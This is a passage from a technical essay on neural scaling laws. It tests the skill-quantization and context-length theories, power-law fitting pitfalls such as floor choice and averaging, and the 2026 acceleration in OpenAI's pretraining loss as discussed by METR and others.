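Given this uncertainty, α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes the 0.076 of Kaplan's group and the 0.35 of the corrected Chinchilla fit, so almost any published exponent for language models would have matched. The choice of 0.083 is also questionable, because that exponent describes the total loss, while the theory describes the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.35, the expected slope would be −1.35, which is slightly closer to the measured one.

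Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the true slope was −1.4. The method gave about −1.1, which implies a scaling exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.4.

The clusters also come from tokens that the smallest model already predicts well, but the scaling law depends on skills that model has not yet learned. The estimate is useful only if the same power law continues to those rarer skills. The algorithm produces the requested number of clusters whether or not the underlying skills are discrete. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They add that some of the sharp drops they saw on single tokens could be noise, because they trained only one model of each size.

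Later work has found more evidence that models learn skills suddenly and in a consistent order. Minniti and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who broke down a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average. Minniti and colleagues also cite evidence from checkpoints that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that people often cannot interpret the skills found by clustering. The scaling exponent depends on how common the skills are, and neither sudden learning nor a consistent order determines it.

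### The link between the exponents for size and data

The skill model can also be tested without identifying any skills. In its basic form, if the exponent for model size is a, the exponent for data must be b = a/(1+a). The original Chinchilla fit had a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and the prediction is

0.34 / 1.34 = 0.25

This is fairly close to 0.28, and closer than the rival assumption that the two exponents are equal. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues reverses this result. It gave a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, and the prediction is

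0.35 / 1.35 = 0.26

The skill model now underestimates the data exponent by 0.11, predicting 0.26 instead of 0.37, while assuming equal size and data exponents would give an error of only 0.02. Ten times as much data removes 45% of the data penalty if the exponent is 0.26, and 57% if it is 0.37. Besiroglu and colleagues found no significant change in the size exponent, so the skill model's apparent success depended on an error in the data exponent.

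The table applies the same test to other exponents already mentioned. Kaplan's group and Michaud's group fitted the total loss, and the other rows describe the reducible loss.

| Fit | Size exponent a | Predicted a/(1+a) | Measured exponent for data or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Michaud and colleagues, Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
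| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Liu and Gore, Farseer models | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, natural English | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The measured exponent is above the prediction in five rows and below it in the sixth. In three rows it is larger than the size exponent, which is impossible in the basic model for any α. The Pythia exponent depends strongly on how the floor is treated. Michaud and colleagues obtained exponents of at most 0.06 for training steps, but fits that include a constant give about one-third for the same family of models.

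Differences in method make the test less decisive than the table suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Pearce and Song attributed much of the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups to whether each group counted embedding parameters. The link between a and b assumes that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, so it matters which parameters researchers count. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged the data too messy to support or contradict their own model.

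The skill model can also be adjusted to fit the corrected exponents. If the time needed to learn a skill of frequency p scales as p^(-0.81), as in the parity experiments, the predicted data exponent rises from 0.26 to 0.32. A power of −0.70 would give 0.37. If rarer skills take up more parameters, α could instead be 0.59, but the skill at rank 1,000 would then need about a hundred times as many parameters as the most common one. The corrected fit is evidence against the simplest version of the model, but not against Zipf-like skills in general.

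Xu and colleagues' Quanta and SoftQ laws assume the link between the two exponents, so their good fit to repeated data does not show that the link holds. A fair test would compare SoftQ with a version in which the two exponents are fitted separately.

### A theory based on context length

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart use context lengths as the components, which avoids the problem of counting skills. A model with little data can use only the last few tokens to predict the next one, and more data lets it use tokens further back. Two measurable properties of the text determine how quickly the loss falls as a result.

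The first property is how strongly tokens are correlated. For every pair of tokens, a researcher can measure how often the second appears n positions after the first, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were independent. The results form a matrix C(n), whose largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance n. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues assume that this value falls as n^(-β).

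The second property is the conditional entropy H_n, the lowest possible average loss for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It cannot increase with n, because extra context never makes an ideal predictor worse. The assumption is that it approaches its limit as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(-γ)

The data exponent follows in three steps:

1. Correlations estimated from D tokens contain sampling noise of size D^(-1/2). A correlation at distance n is therefore detectable only if n^(-β) is larger than a constant times D^(-1/2), which requires D to be at least about n^(2β).
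2. With D tokens, the model can therefore use context up to a horizon of n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model makes good use of everything within the horizon, its loss is close to the entropy at n*. The reducible loss is then proportional to (n*)^(-γ), or D^(-γ/(2β)).

The data exponent is therefore

b = γ/(2β)

This is another mixture of components that a model learns at different times. The component at distance n lowers the loss by an amount proportional to n^(-γ-1), and the model learns it after about n^(2β) tokens. But a component is not a skill, because many skills can depend on a token 20 positions back, and a single skill, such as matching a pronoun to a name, can work at many distances. A match between γ/(2β) and a measured exponent is therefore not direct evidence about whether skills are discrete or have Zipf-like frequencies.

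Step 3 depends on the learner. If the loss at a fixed context length n approaches H_n with exponent δ, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect δ to be small for shallow networks and kernel methods, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. For a transformer trained on short stories, δ was larger than γ/(2β) at every context length they measured, up to 12.

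### TinyStories and WikiText

They tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They could measure β by counting pairs of tokens, but no dataset is large enough to estimate H_n by counting long contexts, so they used trained models instead. A model's loss on the token after the first n tokens is an upper bound on H_n, and for small n this loss stopped changing as they added data. Several architectures gave consistent values of γ, including Mamba, which is not a transformer.

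The data exponent was measured by training models with different maximum context lengths, taking the lowest loss at each dataset size and fitting straight lines on log-log axes. The observed values in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
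| Observed, 5 smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, 8 smallest datasets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed, 12 smallest datasets | 0.149 to 0.175 | not measured |

For TinyStories, the theory implies that doubling the useful context takes 3.4 times as much data and removes 20% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss would take about 42 times as much data.

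The predictions are good, especially since the theory has no adjustable constant to fit to the learning curves, but they are better for small datasets than for large ones. The observed exponent for TinyStories decreases as the fit includes larger datasets, and with 12 points its interval barely overlaps the predicted one. The theory should fail once the horizon approaches the maximum context length, which may explain part of this decrease.

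The theory also predicts the shape of the learning curve at each context length. Let L_n be the loss with n tokens of context. Plotting n^γ L_n against D/n^(2β) should make the curves for all values of n fall on top of one another. The curves matched closely for both datasets. In TinyStories, the match became visibly worse when β was moved outside its measured range or γ outside 0.31 to 0.34.

This collapse is a more demanding test than a single exponent because it involves many curves at once. The vertical alignment is partly built in, since γ comes from the losses of the same kind of model at the largest dataset size. The horizontal alignment is more informative because β comes from counting tokens in the text. The one exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β around 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. That value would imply a data exponent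 of 0.25, but the model's overall loss was still consistent with 0.185.

The derivation concerns the loss above H_∞, but the researchers fitted both γ and the observed data exponent without subtracting a floor. The predicted and observed data exponents can still be compared, because if the loss equals the entropy at the horizon, the slope of the total loss on log-log axes is the slope of the total entropy divided by 2β, whatever the floor. Their agreement therefore supports the idea of a growing horizon. But 0.185 and 0.141 are not exponents of the reducible loss, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.37 of the corrected Chinchilla fit.

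The tests also cover a narrow range. Even with the largest datasets, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models can read more than 100,000 tokens at once. For WikiText, only the first three context lengths were reliable enough to determine γ. The correlations in WikiText follow two power laws, one up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the researchers used the first. If the theory is right, the data exponent for WikiText should change when the horizon passes 32 tokens, unless γ changes in proportion.

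The detection threshold in step 1 is not an absolute limit on learning either. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues note that convolutional networks can beat it on some artificial hierarchical data because they apply the same operation at every position. They leave open whether another architecture could do the same on natural language.

### Board positions in AlphaZero

Games let researchers vary frequencies in a way that ordinary text does not. AlphaZero is an algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself, and its playing strength can grow as a power law in the size of its network. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each position occurred in games of Connect Four and Pentago. The frequencies followed a power law in rank, with an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0. Random play gave a similar pattern, so the pattern comes largely from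 how the games branch and not from strategy.

These frequencies would contradict the quantization model if each position were a separate skill. An exponent 1+α between 0.8 and 1.0 makes α zero or negative, and the model then predicts no improvement with size. Neumann and Gros treat positions as only a proxy for skills, because one skill, such as blocking a row of three, applies to many positions.

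Neumann and Gros therefore tested whether the two exponents change together. AlphaZero has a temperature setting that controls how often it plays moves other than its top-ranked one. Lowering the temperature makes the agents repeat popular games, which steepens the tail of the frequency distribution. In Connect Four, this also changed the scaling exponent for playing strength. The relation between the two exponents was curved, while the quantization model predicts a straight line. Neumann and Gros describe the effect as causal because the quality of the agents' move choices did not change over the relevant range of temperatures.

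But they changed the temperature only after training, so the experiment shows that the choice of test positions affects the measured scaling law, but not that frequencies in the training data determine what a network learns. At the lowest temperatures, positions from the repeated games also made up 75% to 90% of all positions visited, so the slope of the remaining tail may not have mattered much.

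The evidence on the order of learning is better. In Connect Four, the agents had lower errors on common positions than on rare ones, even though the common positions were harder. Common positions occur early in the game, when many continuations are possible, and a conventional solver took far longer to evaluate them. Rare things are often hard, but here frequency and difficulty had opposite effects on the error, and frequency had the larger effect. However, the error rose smoothly with rank rather than in the step that the quantization model assumes.

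Two other games, Oware and Checkers, show a limit of the quantization model. In both, playing strength increased with network size up to a point and then fell. Players remove pieces in these games, so many games end in the same few positions. The larger Oware networks predicted these common endings better and the openings worse, even though the openings matter more for winning. In the quantization model, a larger network keeps the common skills and adds rarer ones. The largest Oware network instead learned the openings and later partly forgot them, possibly because its training targets kept changing as it improved.

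### Frequency or distance?

None of these measurements shows what limits a language model as it trains on more text. Either rare skills or distant correlations could produce the same loss curve, and the two overlap in practice. For example, keeping track of a minor character in a novel is an uncommon task that also needs a long context.

An experiment could distinguish the context-length theory from an explanation based on how often skills are needed. If a researcher cut a corpus into blocks of 32 tokens and shuffled the blocks, the frequency of every token would stay the same, but most correlations beyond 32 tokens would disappear. According to the context-length theory, the model's progress should then slow sharply once its horizon reaches the block length. Skills that need only a short context should keep improving with more data, so a loss that kept falling along the old power law would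 favour the explanation based on skill frequencies.

Existing models could provide a simpler test. Completing "The capital of Bhutan is" requires a rare fact but only a few words of context, while closing a quotation that began 40 tokens earlier is a common task that requires a longer context. A model should learn to close the quotation first if frequency sets the order of learning, and to name the capital first if the distance to the relevant context does.

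## What a good power-law fit can and cannot show

A straight line on a log-log plot shows that a power law describes the measurements over the range they cover. It is much weaker evidence that the power law holds beyond that range, or that a particular mechanism produced it. Other curves can look straight over a short range, and the fitted exponent depends heavily on what a researcher assumes about the irreducible loss.

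### Curves that resemble a power law

*Critical Truths About Power Laws* (Stumpf and Porter, 2012) suggests that a candidate power law should be roughly straight on a log-log plot over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. Loss curves seldom span that much on the vertical axis. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent for data, 0.37, the reducible loss falls a hundredfold only if the data grow about 250,000-fold.

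Over a shorter range, a stretched exponential can easily be mistaken for a power law. The curve exp(-x^0.1) stays within 3.5% of a straight line on log-log axes as x goes from 1 to 100. Extending that line to x = 1,000,000 would predict a loss more than three times too high. A sum of six exponentials, as shown earlier, can stay close to a power law over three orders of magnitude before it starts to fall much faster.

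The exponent can also change partway along the curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

L(x) = E + B x^(-p) [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(-qf)

The reducible loss falls with exponent p when x is well below d and with exponent p + q when x is well above it. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes. Caballero and colleagues' formula extrapolated better than simpler ones on most of the vision and language tasks they tested. But it has six constants instead of three, so a close fit is less surprising.

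A formula fitted only to measurements below a sharp break cannot predict the break. Suppose the exponent drops from 1/3 to 1/6 at ten billion tokens. A developer who extrapolates the earlier power law to a trillion tokens would expect 22% of the reducible loss at the break to remain, but 46% would.

The number of independent points also matters. A power law with a floor has three constants, so three points cannot test it, and five leave only two degrees of freedom for testing the fit. Checkpoints from a single training run provide less evidence than the same number of points from separate runs, because they share the same random initialization and data order.

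Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with the best-fitting exponential plus a constant. This is a useful minimum test, but an exponential has only one time scale, so it is easy to improve on. The comparison does not rule out a stretched exponential, a broken power law or a sum of a few exponentials.

They also compared ways to predict loss from model size and data together. A small neural network trained on the measured losses fitted them better than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, including on points held out for validation. The network contains no theory of scaling, so accurate interpolation is poor evidence for the theory behind a formula.

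### How the floor changes the exponent

An artificial example shows how far a fit without a floor can be off. Suppose the true curve is

L = 2 + 2x^(-0.3)

and a researcher measures it without error at x = 1, 3.16, 10, 31.6 and 100. The losses are 4.00, 3.42, 3.00, 2.71 and 2.50. If the researcher leaves out the floor and fits a straight line to log L against log x, the exponent comes out at 0.10, a third of the true value.

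The line accounts for 98% of the variance in log L and is within 3% of every point, so the plot would show little sign of a problem. But at x = 1,000 the line predicts a loss of 1.93, below the irreducible loss of 2.

The table repeats the fit after subtracting different floors from the same five points.

| Floor subtracted | Fitted exponent | Variance explained | Predicted total loss at x = 1,000 |
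|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 98.3% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 2.03 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.30 | 100% | 2.25 |
| 2.3 | 0.46 | 98.9% | 2.38 |

A floor that is too low makes the exponent too small, and one that is too high makes it too large. All four lines fit the measured losses to within 4%, so with errors of a few per cent the researcher could not tell which exponent was right, even though the largest is more than four times the smallest. Barkeshli and colleagues warn of errors of more than twofold in real scaling data, which arise in the same way.

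Fitting the floor E along with the other constants avoids this bias but leaves a large uncertainty in the exponent b, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. A fitted exponent near 1/3 is therefore only weak evidence for a theory that predicts 1/3 if the researcher was free to choose the floor. Measurements at larger x reduce the uncertainty most, because the four predictions diverge there.

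### The standards of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

The usual statistical standard for power laws comes from *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009). It applies to frequency distributions, such as city populations or word counts, in which each observation is a separate draw. The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, together with the smallest value above which the power law holds.
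2. Draw many artificial samples from the fitted power law and measure how far each one lies from its own best fit. Reject the power law if no more than 10% of them lie further away than the real data do.
3. Compare the power law with rivals, such as a log-normal distribution or a stretched exponential, by how probable each makes the data.

Clauset and colleagues applied these steps to 24 datasets that other researchers had described as power laws. The second step ruled out a power law for seven of them. They found the evidence truly convincing in only one case, the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, where the fit was excellent and no other distribution was plausible. This supports Zipf's law for words, but the scaling theories depend on a similar law for skills.

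The procedure is designed for samples drawn from a distribution, so it doesn't carry over directly to loss curves, where the researcher chooses each value of x and measures the loss there, with some error. Clauset and colleagues warn that fitting a straight line to a log-log histogram can give badly wrong exponents for frequency data. Their warning doesn't apply in the same way to a regression of measured losses on model size, where least squares is reasonable if the errors are well understood.

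The reasoning behind the second and third steps still applies. A researcher can train several models with different random seeds to measure the size of the errors, then check whether the curve misses the points by more than that. Rival formulas should be fitted with the same flexibility, including a separate floor for each. The hardest test is to fit each formula to the smaller models and predict the results of the largest ones, as Xu and colleagues did with dataset size.

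### Human practice curves

Psychologists had a similar dispute about how people improve with practice. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), Newell and Rosenbloom collected results from tasks as different as making cigars and reading upside-down text. The time people took fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts N, above a floor:

T = A + B N^(-b)

Many psychologists came to treat this "power law of practice" as a fact that every theory of learning had to explain. But much of the evidence came from averages over people or tasks.

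In *The Power Law Repealed*, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) fitted a power law and an exponential to 7,910 individual learning curves in 40 datasets, from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged dataset, and averaging shifted the results towards the power law.

A mixture of exponentials would produce this shift. Suppose one person's time above the floor halves every 5 attempts, another's every 50 and a third's every 500. As the fast learners approach the floor, the average time above it takes more and more attempts to halve, although each person's halving rate stays the same.

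Not every averaged power law is an artefact. In *Genuine Power Curves in Forgetting*, Wixted and Ebbesen (1997) found that power laws also described forgetting in individual people. In *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998) argued that people switch strategies during practice, for instance from calculating an answer to remembering it. Power laws fitted better when they analysed each strategy separately. One person's curve can therefore also combine several strategies, and a power law may hold for each strategy even if it fits the whole curve poorly.

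Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) moved further from the power law in *Refining the Law of Practice*. They allowed for an initial delay, so that improvement could be slow, then fast, then slow again. Their statistical method pooled information across people while limiting the distortion from averaging. The results favoured a delayed exponential in a clear majority of the experimental tasks. The token losses measured by Wang and colleagues have a similar shape, with a plateau before the fall.

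A language model's mean loss is an average over tokens or skills instead of people. A power law can forecast that mean accurately without describing any individual token or skill, so it can't predict when a particular ability will appear.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A record of loss over calendar time also mixes different learners, because each new model may come from a new recipe. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Base models have finished pretraining but not the later training stages.

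Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by 12%. At the earlier rate, it fell by 0.066 in three years.

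The ratio is less certain than the existence of a bend. Fitting two connected lines means estimating four constants, including the date of the break, from at most 13 points. METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

A scaling law for one fixed recipe would not produce this bend under steady growth in computing power. Suppose the reducible loss falls as computing power to the power −1/6, the exponent in Liu and Gore's theory, and a developer uses ten times as much computing power each year. The reducible loss falls to 68% of its starting value, then 46%, then 32%, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. For the decline to speed up, computing power must grow faster than before or the recipe must change.

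Researchers combine the effects of more computing power and better methods into one measure, effective compute, which is the computing power the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) builds on the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to separate the two effects. It estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year from better methods alone.

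The effective compute implied by OpenAI's numbers depends on the irreducible loss of the test code, which is unknown. If the reducible loss is R and falls by s a year, an exponent of 1/6 implies that effective compute grows by a factor of exp(6s/R) a year. The table applies this formula to METR's two slopes, for three assumed values of R at the time of the break.

| Assumed reducible loss | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth after |
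|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.6-fold | 23-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.9-fold | 110-fold |

The same sevenfold change in slope could therefore mean either a return to ordinary growth or exceptionally fast growth. The exponent is also an assumption. It comes from a theory of ordinary language modelling and may differ for OpenAI's code. In every row, growth before 2026 is slower than better methods alone would normally produce. This suggests that OpenAI's released base models improved unusually little in those years, which makes the later slope look steeper by comparison.

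gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the bend in this way. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model that appeared around March 2026. The timing fits the bend well. But gw relies on public remarks and outside estimates of how long training takes, and presents the account as the default hypothesis to beat.

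Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but had fallen substantially by GPT-6.2. He also questions the measurements, because the held-out dataset is small and OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer packs more text into each token, the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected switch would make the decline before 2026 look too slow, but it could not by itself explain a fall that began two years after the switch.

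### Changing recipes and changing slopes

A new recipe can include better data as well as a better training method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by combining public models and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than losses, which are hard to compare when the training data differ. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, far fewer than current models use, so the split may be different at larger scales.

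Some improvements matter more at larger scales, and these change the slope of a scaling law as well as its height. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain follows a power law between those points, effective compute rises as actual compute to the power 1.11. A loss exponent of 1/6 (about 0.167) then becomes about 0.185.

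A line through successive models over time therefore joins points from several scaling laws, and its slope need not match any of their exponents. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of date, which would show how much of the acceleration came from larger budgets. To measure a change in the exponent, OpenAI would also have to train models with an old recipe and a new one, each at several sizes.

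### Loss and capability

Even when measured accurately, pretraining loss reflects only part of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and o3 had a score of 149.

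Capability over time raises the same statistical question as loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curve shapes by how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. On the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single line did best. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning within the same few months, so the better fit of two lines does not show which change was responsible.

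Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either its own capability index or Epoch AI's. Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

In a December research note, METR researchers suggested that the mismatch between loss and capability arose because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Improvements in this ability could have raised benchmark scores while the pretraining loss barely moved, hiding the later effect of better base models. If this hypothesis is right, tests that allow only very short answers should show a bend in early 2026 closer to the one in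 OpenAI's loss.
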